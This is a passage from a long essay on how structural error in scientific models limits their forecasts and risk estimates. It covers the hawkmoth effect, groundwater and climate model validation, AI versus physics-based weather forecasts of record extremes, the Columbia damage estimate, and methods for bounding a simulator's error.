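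The second theorem shows that infinitely many polynomials (sums of multiples of powers of x) have coefficients that are all close to 1 or larger in size, but take only tiny values between 0 and 1. For example, x^100 − x^101 never exceeds 0.004 in that range. A modeller could add terms to an equation that look large but almost cancel, and the result would still count as a small change.

The theorems show that the test is weak, but they do little to undermine the fish pond example. The slopes of the two curves never differ by more than 2 per cent, so the model also responds to a change in population almost exactly as the true rule does. In a pond, x always lies between 0 (empty) and 1 (full), so Nabergall and colleagues' objection that the correction becomes large outside that range doesn't apply. The exact form of the correction hardly matters either, because errors in this system double every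 week, and the forecasts would stay together only if the weekly errors cancelled almost perfectly.

The pond example therefore shows that an ensemble can give a high probability to the wrong outcome even when its equation is very nearly right. This is to be expected if the system is strongly chaotic, the observations are good and the forecast reaches far enough ahead. The example can't show how often real forecasts meet those conditions.

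### Hurricane Sandy and other cases

Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural error is sometimes the bigger problem. Their clearest case is Hurricane Sandy, which hit the New York area in October 2012. Seven to ten days ahead, the European forecasting centre's ensemble correctly predicted that the storm would come ashore there, while the American centre's ensemble predicted that it would go out to sea. Both ensembles allowed for uncertainty about the starting state, and Nabergall and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small differences in the structure of the models. The comparison does not fully isolate structural error, because the two centres also make their own estimates of the starting state, and the GraphCast experiments in the previous section showed how hard it is to separate the two kinds of error.

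They also say that meteorologists generally accept structural error as the main source of error growth in weather forecasts. Otherwise, better models could not have improved forecasts as quickly as they have. Leaving out a process can do even more harm. The ozone hole depends on chemical reactions on the surfaces of clouds high above the poles, and a model without those reactions would not produce the hole from any starting state.

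Climate modellers report that most small changes, such as retuning a parameter, make little difference to a model's average climate or its forecasts. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that people have to find out case by case which models are sensitive to their structure.

### Who has to show what

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms. They maintain that if a model's dynamics is structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can provide probabilities for decisions. This is narrower than the 2014 claim, which covered any nonlinear model with the slightest error. It also leaves open how far into a forecast the limit lies, which a user needs to know.

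In *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, Dethier (2021) argues that the comparison with chaos has misled both sides. Whether an error matters depends on how far ahead the forecast looks and how much error is acceptable. Newton's theory of gravity has the wrong structure for Mercury's orbit, but after a century its prediction of the planet's position is off by only about a fortieth of the moon's apparent width. Conversely, a model whose errors never grow may be too inaccurate to use from the start.

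Dethier tests a conclusion by asking whether it would survive if we replaced an assumption with another that fits the evidence about as well. Johannes Kepler's first law puts the sun at one focus of a planet's elliptical orbit, from which we can derive a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Putting the sun at the centre of the ellipse instead gives a force that grows in proportion to the distance. For a nearly circular orbit, astronomers using seventeenth-century instruments could barely distinguish the two positions, so the derivation was poor evidence for the law of gravity, even though the law was very nearly right. This example does not involve chaos. Dethier thinks the hawkmoth argument explains why climate models are not more precise about particular towns and regions, and gives us reason to doubt that they soon will be. On this reading, it does not lower confidence in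 the results that climate scientists have already tested.

According to the 2014 paper, anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model has the burden of arguing that the model is structurally stable. Lam calls this demand hopeless if taken strictly, because it could disqualify most climate models. Lam would instead have modellers make sure that the prediction they need is stable enough for its purpose. This is close to the physicist Pierre Duhem's principle that a model's conclusions should remain approximately correct when its assumptions are only approximately true. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a 2026 teaching guide, cites Duhem's principle and lists the hawkmoth effect beside the butterfly effect among the reasons models are fragile. The guide uses "hawkmoth effect" to mean only that results can depend on ambiguities in a model's structure, which Nabergall and colleagues do not dispute.

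Lam's demand is more reasonable. A toy example doesn't oblige every modeller to prove a theorem, but it does show that having nearly correct equations is not a sufficient reason to trust a probability. Someone who offers a probability for a decision should have evidence that the model's probabilities are reliable for that quantity at that horizon. People can check forecasts they make often, so Frigg and colleagues are too pessimistic when they say that outside their thought experiment nobody can tell when a model's probabilities are misleading. The Freshman could have compared a few dozen of his old eight-week forecasts with counts of the fish. Nobody can yet do this for a forecast of the hottest day in London in 2080. The main alternative is to try out changes to the model, which covers only the changes somebody has thought of.

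### Short forecasts and long-run statistics

Part of the dispute comes from the difference between predicting a particular week and predicting a long-run average. The fish-pond forecasts predict the population in a given week and depend on the starting population. In a 2017 draft, Nabergall and colleagues point out that climate projections describe how averages will change under different conditions, such as different amounts of greenhouse gas, and are meant not to depend on the starting state. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016), Goodwin and Winsberg similarly argue that such differences limit the pond's force as an argument by analogy.

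The pond example partly supports them. At 16 and 32 weeks, the Freshman's and Senior's forecasts were similar again because both had spread out into nearly the same long-run pattern. The Freshman would have done much better if he had bet only on how often the pond is nearly full over many years.

Frigg and colleagues reply that this can't be relied on in general, and the logistic map is a simple illustration. With 3.84 in place of the Freshman's 4, the population settles into a cycle of three values, about 0.149, 0.488 and 0.959. With 3.82, it keeps varying irregularly. The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 after one week, as in the fish pond. Yet the population regularly falls between 0.6 and 0.8 with 3.82, and never does with 3.84 once the cycle has set in. The error here is only in a number, which a modeller could correct, but the example shows that long-run statistics can be as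 sensitive as a forecast for a single week.

The real climate is also difficult to model because the conditions that drive it keep changing and it may have no settled long-run pattern to match. Some climate models predict that global warming will cause a massive collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, while others that treat ocean mixing slightly differently do not.

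## Philosophical arguments about open systems, and the record of models in use

A modeller who can't show that her equations are nearly right can still compare their results with measurements. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that no amount of agreement with measurements would prove a model of a natural system true. At the time, the US government was considering burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and modellers were describing their groundwater models as "verified" or "validated". The International Atomic Energy Agency had defined a validated model as one that represents the processes in a real system well.

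### Why agreement with data does not verify a model

According to Oreskes and colleagues, people who infer that a model is true because its predictions matched the data are affirming the consequent, a logical mistake. Suppose someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay at home and work on this paper." A friend who finds the speaker at home writing would make the same mistake by concluding that it must be raining, when the sun could be out. The prediction could also fail. It might rain, but the friend finds the house empty because the speaker's mother has died. The speaker's plan was sincere but left out something that could interfere with it. This is always possible in an open system, one affected by things outside the model's boundary that are not all known or controlled.

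Groundwater models also lack data. They require a value for how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but geologists usually measure this on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks, which can be kilometres wide. Drilling more holes would change the flow, and perfect knowledge would require mining out the whole region. Modellers therefore adjust the unknown values until the model reproduces the water levels in existing wells.

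More than one set of values can fit the same measurements. In a steady underground reservoir fed by rain, the water levels depend on the ratio of how fast rain soaks in to how easily water passes through the rock. If a modeller doubles both, the water level in every well stays the same, but the water moves twice as fast. Two models could therefore match the measured levels equally well, while one predicts that leaked waste will reach a village in 1,000 years and the other predicts 500.

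Some modellers fit the model to half of their data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fails this test and the modellers then adjust it again, so the second half of the data becomes part of the fitting. They also cite a review of five groundwater models whose predictions researchers later checked against events. None of the models had predicted accurately. Such models typically failed because they were based on a wrong picture of the underground system or because conditions changed unexpectedly.

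Oreskes and colleagues accept that their logical argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it gives no more reason to distrust a groundwater model than to distrust a calculation that a bridge will stand. They also give a more useful account of confirmation, in which successful tests make a model more credible by degrees, especially if the tests are numerous and varied. They conclude that models are mainly useful for guiding further study, but this doesn't follow for a model that has predicted well many times.

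### A banknote in the wind

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright questions whether the laws in a model hold outside the laboratory at all. In her best-known example, which comes from Otto Neurath, the wind sweeps away a thousand-dollar bill in St Stephen's Square in Vienna, and a physicist has to predict where it will land. The blog post *can philosophy enlighten climate science* (2013) compares this example with climate modelling.

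To predict a banknote's motion from Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, a physicist must know the force on the note. A breeze of 5 metres per second pushes on a note that faces it squarely with more than fifteen times the note's weight, but hardly pushes on one that is edge-on. As the note flutters, the force varies between these extremes, and the note disturbs the air around it.

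Cartwright, in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, uses Newton's law to attack the belief that the same laws hold everywhere. She argues that the evidence for a law comes from situations in which physicists can model the forces, and supports the law only there. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she says that laws need "very special arrangements", and that other parts of nature are only roughly regular or behave in their own ways. Lipton illustrates the idea with planets that obey laws and a fluttering banknote that may not. If Cartwright is right, there may be no exact law for the banknote's motion, in which case better instruments and computers could not make a model of it as accurate as we like.

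The usual reply is that a law can hold even where nobody can do the calculation. Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* defends laws that all physical events obey. The lecture *Reduction to the Fundamental* quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known and that the equations were just too complicated to solve. At the time, chemists could calculate little beyond the hydrogen molecule. They have since used the same quantum theory to calculate the properties of many thousands of molecules, so their earlier difficulty was not a sign that the laws failed for larger molecules.

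In *Unsteady aerodynamics of fluttering and tumbling plates* (2005), Andersen, Pesavento and Wang filmed small plates falling through water, worked out the forces on the plates from their accelerations, and compared the results with solutions of the standard equations of fluid flow. The equations could account for both fluttering and tumbling. Cartwright could answer that a tank of still water is the kind of special arrangement she means. But the square differs from the tank mainly in having gusts that nobody has measured, and that lack of measurements explains the failed prediction without any failure of the laws.

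Cartwright admits in her *Reply* to critics that "the case is still out". The evidence from chemistry and fluttering plates, together with Carroll's case that the everyday laws are known, favours laws that hold everywhere. Whether or not they do, Cartwright's practical advice to judge each extension of a theory on its own evidence still holds. She notes in an *Introduction* to her book that scientists have sometimes extended theories to new areas with striking success and have very often failed. Someone who released a thousand notes in similar winds could learn how often they land in each part of the square, even though nobody can predict any single note's path.

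### Irregular systems and useful models

In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that a predictive model depends on regular behaviour, that most systems do not behave regularly, and that we will therefore only ever be able to model small portions of reality. They deny that anyone can reliably predict the climate for the next hundred years, and they expect plans to program living cells like computers to fail.

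Whether a system is regular depends on what someone measures. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023) gives the example of COVID-19. No equation predicts what one person will do, but epidemiologists could model the movement of large groups. They summarised much of what they didn't know about the virus in its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. People also changed this number by staying at home, which made long forecasts much harder. Similarly, an astronomer can treat a star as a perfect sphere when studying how it ages over billions of years, but perhaps not when studying how sound waves cross it.

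The article accepts that a perfect replica of a system at every scale is still only an aspiration. Landgrebe and Smith are right that no model captures everything about the climate, but this doesn't show that no model can predict the Earth's average surface temperature well enough to be useful.

The philosopher Wendy Parker proposed a more practical standard in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009). She argued that scientists should ask whether the evidence supports the claim that a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it confirms the model as a whole, since everyone knows the model is partly false. A climate model whose mountains are a kilometre too low may be adequate for estimating global warming but useless for predicting snow in an Alpine valley.

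Modellers can abuse this standard. The Yucca Mountain modellers also said that a model need only be adequate for its purpose, which in their case was to show compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues object that this assumes the regulations are adequate. They also ask who decides what accuracy is acceptable, since a modeller who misses a target could relax it. Parker's standard therefore works best when the people who depend on the prediction set the tolerance and horizon before they see the results.

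### Forecasts that people could check

Weather forecasts have improved steadily, even though the atmosphere is an open system and weather models have structural errors. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet reported in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Machine learning may be speeding up this improvement, at least for some kinds of weather. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

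Climate projections are harder to check because the results take decades to arrive. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and Schmidt, 2020) compared 17 projections of global surface temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten agreed. A climate model doesn't predict how much greenhouse gas people will emit, so its user has to guess. To allow for wrong guesses, the researchers also compared the warming relative to the extra heat trapped by the gases and other influences. On that measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations.

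That is good evidence against Landgrebe and Smith, but only for one quantity over a few decades. It is weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be, because the models share much of their physics and all describe the same warming planet. It also doesn't show that the models can adequately predict rainfall in one region, or the climate of a much warmer world.

### Weather beyond the historical record

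Machine-learning weather models learn from past weather instead of solving equations for the motion of the air, so they might do well on ordinary days but fail when the weather goes beyond anything in their training data.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three machine-learning models, including GraphCast, with HRES, the European forecasting centre's detailed single forecast. They counted a record whenever the weather at a grid point in 2020 went beyond the 1979–2017 range for that calendar month, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The machine-learning models mostly did better than HRES across all days, but HRES did better on the records at nearly every forecast horizon. The machine-learning models also fell further short when a record was broken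 by a larger margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

According to two studies from October 2026, much of this is due to the comparison. The models were trained to minimise squared error, which is best done by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees and the record is 40. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would be 39, which misses the record and is 3 degrees too low if the high reaches 42. HRES is a single run of a physical model and does not average in this way.

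Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared ensemble forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability it gave to a heat record and the outcome, counted as 1 for a record and 0 for no record, so lower scores are better. Three days ahead, the score of Google's WeatherNext 2 was 24 per cent lower than that of the European centre's physics-based ensemble. Up to five days ahead, 39 to 45 per cent of the heat records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction based on the physical model's past errors reduced its share to 9 to 16 per cent, but its probabilities were still less accurate than WeatherNext 2's.

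These results depend partly on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather. One contained 622,799 heat records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. They then checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 and a second machine-learning ensemble still did better than the physics-based ensemble, but 50 to 52 per cent of the station records were hotter than all of their runs, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

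*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four machine-learning ensembles on heat, cold and wind. Judged against one of these reconstructions, all four forecast heat and cold records two to ten days ahead better than the physics-based ensemble did. Their results for wind were mixed, and one ensemble was 29 per cent worse at two days. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) similarly found that machine-learning models usually had more potential to predict extremes than physics-based models when the two were compared fairly.

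The claim that these models cannot forecast beyond local records was therefore too strong. Weather that breaks a local record may also resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's training data, since a temperature unprecedented in London can be ordinary in Delhi. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, perhaps because the rain resembled that of past storms elsewhere.

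There is much less evidence about the most extreme records. Van Velthoven and colleagues found only 28 cases in 2022 where heat exceeded the old record by more than twice the typical year-to-year variation in the month's highest temperature. Each case was a single grid point at a single time, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. In forecasts of such records two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 61 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble, but the gain came from giving less probability to records that did not happen. On the 28 that did, its forecasts were 18 per cent worse. Neither figure is enough to choose a model for an unprecedented heatwave, especially as scoring only the records that occurred favours a model that predicts too many.

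### The estimate of damage to Columbia

Eighty-two seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit its left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, a formula fitted to tests in which small pieces of debris hit the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) estimated that the foam was 400 times larger than the pieces in those tests.

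Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in earlier tests. Those tests were good evidence of that tendency, but only for small debris. The foam had in fact hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. The engineers' reassuring estimate for that area was also an extrapolation, from tests with ice. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. When investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at such a panel, it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

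The foam caused the accident, but the engineers' assessment helped persuade managers that the strike did not endanger the flight. The engineers knew that the foam was outside Crater's tested range, but they mistakenly assumed they knew which way the model would be wrong there.

### Two ways out of model-land

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses "model-land" to mean an imaginary world in which people test models only against other models and treat the results as facts about reality. It distinguishes "weather-like" tasks, in which people can check the same forecasting system against outcomes many times, from "climate-like" tasks, in which they can't. A system that issues a forecast every six hours produces about 7,300 forecasts in five years, but today's models will be long out of use before anyone can check a forecast for 2099.

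Frequently checking forecasts against outcomes is valuable because the outcomes include the effects of everything the modellers left out. A broken sensor, a wrong equation or an unknown process can make forecasts worse, and the forecaster can measure the resulting error without knowing its cause. The past error rate is a good guide to how wrong tomorrow's forecast may be if that forecast comes from the same system, for the same quantity and horizon, and in similar conditions.

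When one of these changes, the old error rate may no longer apply. A weather model's good record at five days, for example, does not carry over to its forecast for a date next year. A single long-range forecast has no error rate of its own, and an unprecedented event may depend on processes that made no difference in any earlier test. Earlier successes can still support a prediction, but only if there is reason to think the same processes will control the result.

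The first way out of model-land is to keep testing a model against outcomes that were not used to build it. This works only for weather-like tasks, where it can also show when to ignore the model. Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that takes up to 72 hours to decide whether to release money after an alert. Forecasters could confidently predict a heatwave in Pakistan several days ahead, which left enough time to help vulnerable people. Where forecasts turn out to contain little information, Thompson and Smith would advise the charities to decide on other grounds, even if no better forecast is available.

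For climate-like tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend expert judgement about how the model relates to the real world, with a clear statement of its limits. Their example comes from the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The central 90 per cent of the model results gave a range for global temperature in 2100, but the IPCC's experts put the chance that the real temperature would fall in that range at only about two-thirds. This raised the chance of a result outside the range from 10 per cent to about 33. (The IPCC's term was "likely", which it defines as a chance of at least 66 per cent, so the experts did not rule out a higher figure.)

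Thompson and Smith base their caution partly on the hawkmoth effect, but their distinction between the two kinds of task holds however that dispute is resolved. Expert judgement is clearly the weaker way out, because the experts may have built the models and have few outcomes against which to check this kind of judgement. But people who take the models' 90 per cent at face value are also making a judgement, that the models have no structural error.

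## How to turn an imperfect model into a probability

Suppose an engineer simulates a warehouse robot and calculates a one-in-a-million chance that it will hit someone in any one shift. The calculation assumes the simulator is right about everything that affects collisions. Deciding whether the robot can work among people requires the chance of a collision in the real warehouse, which has to allow for the simulator being wrong.

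### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a basic rule of probability to make this allowance:

P(failure) = P(failure if the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if the model is unsound) × P(unsound)

A model is sound in this sense if its theory and equations are accurate enough for the question and the calculation has no mistakes.

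Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator is unsound, and that the robot's risk would then be one in a thousand per shift. The first term, for a sound simulator, is 0.99 in a million, and the second, for an unsound one, is 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and 91 per cent of it comes from the second term. If a redesign cut the simulated risk to one in a billion, the total would only fall to about 10 in a million.

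This matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. If the simulated risk were 10 per cent, the same doubts would change it only to 9.9 per cent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^(−40) when speaking about the dangers of particle colliders, but nobody can be that sure of an argument. Doubt about a model can raise such a risk far more than it can lower it because, as Ord and colleagues point out, a risk already close to zero has almost no room to fall.

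### Tests without a failure

Engineers often estimate the simulated risk by running many tests and counting the failures, but sometimes there are none. If the chance of failure in each run is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. For a robot that completes 100,000 simulated shifts without a failure, the limit is 3 in 100,000. If its simulated risk were higher, at least 95 per cent of sets of 100,000 shifts would include a failure.

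The runs have to be independent. If they all use the same shelf layout, and the layout affects the risk, 100,000 runs provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns against adding up the limits for separate hazards, because the total becomes too pessimistic. Suppose an engineer tests ten hazards in 1,000 runs each and sees no failures. The limit for each hazard is 0.3 per cent, so the ten limits add up to 3 per cent. But if the total risk were even 0.3 per cent, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in any of the tests, so the proper limit on the total is 0.3 per cent.

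More simulated runs reduce only the first term of the formula. With the engineer's earlier guesses about the simulator, the limits per million shifts are:

| Simulated shifts without a failure | Limit on the simulated risk | Limit including doubt about the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 307 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 40 |
| 1 million | 3 | 13 |
| 10 million | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| 1 billion | 0.003 | 10.0 |

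Going from 10,000 simulated shifts to 100,000 cuts the overall limit by a factor of almost eight, but going from 10 million to a billion cuts it by only 3 per cent. The extra runs help so little because they would look the same whether or not the simulator was sound. If the programmers left out wet floors, the simulated robot will never skid on one, however many shifts it works. Real shifts don't have this problem, but using them alone, the engineer would need 300,000 without a collision to get a limit of 10 in a million.

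### Measuring the model's error

Calling a model either sound or unsound is crude. With measurements of the target system, a statistician can instead estimate how far off the model is. The standard method comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, and treats each measurement as a sum:

measurement = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy is the difference between the real system and the model's output when the model's parameters have their best values. It can vary with the conditions, so it is an unknown curve. Kennedy and O'Hagan start with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which similar conditions are likely to have similar discrepancies. Each measurement then narrows the range of plausible curves near the conditions where it was taken. The statistician estimates the parameters at the same time,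 a step called calibration.

Frigg and colleagues complained that there is no standard way to spread probability over a set of functions. A Gaussian process is one way, but the statistician has to choose it, and the choice can affect the answer.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tested the method on an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. In the model, work is β times effort, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true β is 0.65. The real machine also loses some work to friction:

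work = 0.65 × effort / (1 + 0.05 × effort)

At an effort of 4, the model with the correct β gives 2.6 units of work, while the real machine does only 2.17.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) reports estimates of β that ignore the discrepancy. With 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate was 0.562, with an uncertainty of 0.029. With 91 measurements, it was 0.571, with an uncertainty of 0.012. The first estimate was about three times its stated uncertainty away from the true value, and the second was more than six times. More data therefore makes the modeller more confident in a wrong value, and with unlimited data the estimate would be 0.565 with no uncertainty.

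Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then added a discrepancy but assumed almost nothing about its shape. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, report that this gave estimates of 0.535 from 31 measurements and 0.533 from 61. Both are further from the true value of 0.65 than the 0.570 estimated from 31 measurements when the discrepancy was ignored. The stated uncertainty was much wider, and so less overconfident, but O'Hagan notes that the result still missed the true value.

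We can measure only the sum of the model output and the discrepancy. At an effort of 2, the machine does 1.18 units of work, which fits both a β of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12 and a β of 0.55 with a discrepancy of +0.08. Statisticians therefore call β "not identifiable". To separate the two, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan had to add what an engineer would know about friction. They assumed that the discrepancy starts at zero, is flat at first, and is falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates then rose to 0.641 and 0.638.

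Li and Xiong propose a different method that needs some knowledge of the model's error, but in less detail. In one of their examples, a ball falls through air and the model leaves out air resistance. The true acceleration due to gravity is set at 10 metres per second squared, but the best-fitting value is 7.41. If we assume the model is right on average over the first half-second, before air resistance has built up, the estimate rises to 8.94. Getting 10 would require already knowing the average discrepancy over the whole second.

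### Predicting outside the measured range

A wrong β makes predictions within the range of the measurements only slightly less accurate, because the data determine the sum of the model and the discrepancy even if each is wrong. O'Hagan found that predictions of the machine's work at an effort of 1.5 were good and improved with more data.

Outside that range, the measurements do not constrain the sum. With measurements only up to an effort of 4, extra data did not improve the prediction at 6, and predictions further out got worse. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to its starting assumption that the discrepancy averages zero, so the prediction is just the calibrated model with a wide margin of error that may still be too narrow. The correct β alone would not help. At an effort of 20, the real machine does 6.5 units of work, while the model predicts 13 with the correct β and about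 11 with the wrong value of 0.57.

Another of O'Hagan's examples is an object in a hot medium that is cooling, so the object warms up and then cools. Its true peak temperature is 12.2 units, at time 2.24. Fitted to 91 measurements up to time 1, a slightly wrong model with no discrepancy term predicted a peak of 19.4, with an uncertainty of 1.6, at time 5.0. Fitted to measurements up to time 4, which included the peak, the same model gave a peak of 11.85. The early measurements barely showed how the object would cool, so the model's error about cooling distorted its predictions for later times.

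*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term when the differences between the measurements and the calibrated model form a smooth pattern instead of random scatter. This check is sensible, but a model can pass it and still be wrong. O'Hagan points out that even for the simple machine, it takes a lot of data to see that the line is curved.

For the robot, this method could correct a simulator whose braking distances are a little too short. The engineer could measure the error on dry floors at several speeds and use those measurements to correct the simulated distance at speeds in between. These measurements would not show how far the robot slides on a wet floor. Someone would have to measure that or know enough about tyres to estimate it. Until then, the chance that the simulator is unsound includes the chance that it is wrong about wet floors.

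### Errors that build up over many steps

A simulator usually moves forward in short steps, and each step can add some error. Suppose that, from any state, the model's probability for any set of possible next states is wrong by at most d. Then its probability for any event over T steps is wrong by at most

1 − (1 − d)^T

If d is 0.001 and T is 100, this is about 0.095. So if the model gives an event a 20 per cent chance, the true chance is between about 10 and 30 per cent.

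The bound comes from imagining the model and the real system running side by side from the same state. Their probabilities for the next step overlap by at least 1 − d, so we can pair their random outcomes to make them move to the same state with at least that probability. The chance that they are still together after T steps is then at least (1 − d)^T. An event can happen in one and not the other only if they have separated, so the model's probability for any event is off by at most 1 − (1 − d)^T. Bian and Abate (2017) prove this bound in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* and show that it is the tightest possible without further assumptions. For example, if a real machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down at each step and the model leaves breakdowns out, the model underestimates the probability of a breakdown within 100 steps by about 0.095, the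 maximum the bound allows.

An error of this size would make the model useless for very small risks. To show that an estimated risk over 100 steps is off by no more than one in a million, the engineer would need d to be about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, just ruling out an outcome with that probability would take about 300 million observed steps in which it never occurred.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, often by practising in a model. Researchers in the field have long used a looser bound, called the simulation lemma, on the error in the program's expected total reward. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this error can grow with the square of the horizon, which is why some researchers let programs practise for fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*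 (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual proof overcounts the error because it can treat more than 100 per cent of the probability as misplaced. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, each later step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, and d is 0.02. The total reward can be at most 100, yet the old bound allows an error of 198. Lobel and Parr's bound is 66, and they describe a case where the error reaches it.

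### Why the bound fails for deterministic models

The bound is useless for two slightly different deterministic models. Suppose a model puts a robot exactly 1 metre from a wall after one step, but the real robot is 1.001 metres away. The model gives the 1-metre position a probability of 1, while its true probability is 0. So d is 1, the same as if the model had put the robot in another building, and the error bound is 1 from the first step onwards. The two fish pond rules have the same problem, even though they are close.

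Noise in the real system can make the bound useful again. Suppose bumps in the floor shift the robot randomly by about a centimetre at each step, and the model includes this. The real robot could then end up anywhere in a range a few centimetres wide, and the model predicts almost the same range, offset by a millimetre. If the shifts follow a bell curve, d is about 0.4 times the model's error divided by the typical shift, or 0.4 × (1 mm / 10 mm) = 0.04. Bian and Abate prove more generally that if the probabilities of the next state change smoothly with the present state, nearby states have nearly the same future.

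They use this to replace a continuous system with a finite one. In their example, the chance of rain depends on the humidity and on whether it rained the day before. They divided humidity into 1,000 bands and calculated a 36.54 per cent chance of two rainy days in a row within the next three days. This result is guaranteed to be within 0.3 percentage points of the exact answer, which is 36.58 per cent.

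This works only if the noise is in the real system. Adding noise to the simulator of a machine that has none leaves d at 1, because the machine still goes to a single point. The noise must also affect every quantity that the model gets wrong. If there are many steps, d must be very small. With d at 0.04, the error could reach 0.34 after 10 steps and 0.98 after 100. Bringing it back down to 0.095 after 100 steps would require a model error of about a fortieth of a millimetre per step.

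For a deterministic system, it is usually better to measure the error as a distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the error over many steps depends on how much the model stretches the gap between two nearby states at each step. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 millimetre. If the gap doubles at each step, as it does on average in the fish pond, the error can exceed a metre after ten steps. If the gap stays the same, the error is at most 10 millimetres after ten steps and 100 after a hundred. If the gap shrinks by a tenth at each step, because the robot keeps correcting its course, the error never exceeds 10 millimetres. The engineer can then use a safety margin instead of a probability. If the simulated robot never comes within 10 millimetres of a shelf, the real one won't hit it, provided the limits on the error are right.

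### Is the chance of an unsound model just a guess?

The engineer's 1 per cent was a guess, but using the simulated risk on its own assumes that the simulator is certainly sound or that its flaws would not raise the risk, which is also a guess. A rough number is enough to show whether that assumption matters. If the chance of an unsound simulator is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the total risk is 2 in a million. If it is 10 per cent, the total is about 101 in a million. This range is too wide to support a precise figure, but even its lower end is twice the simulated risk.

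Some evidence can narrow the guess. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation, and give examples of each. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, which was too low because his theory was incomplete: nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium, so they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a calculation error, because two pieces of software used different units.

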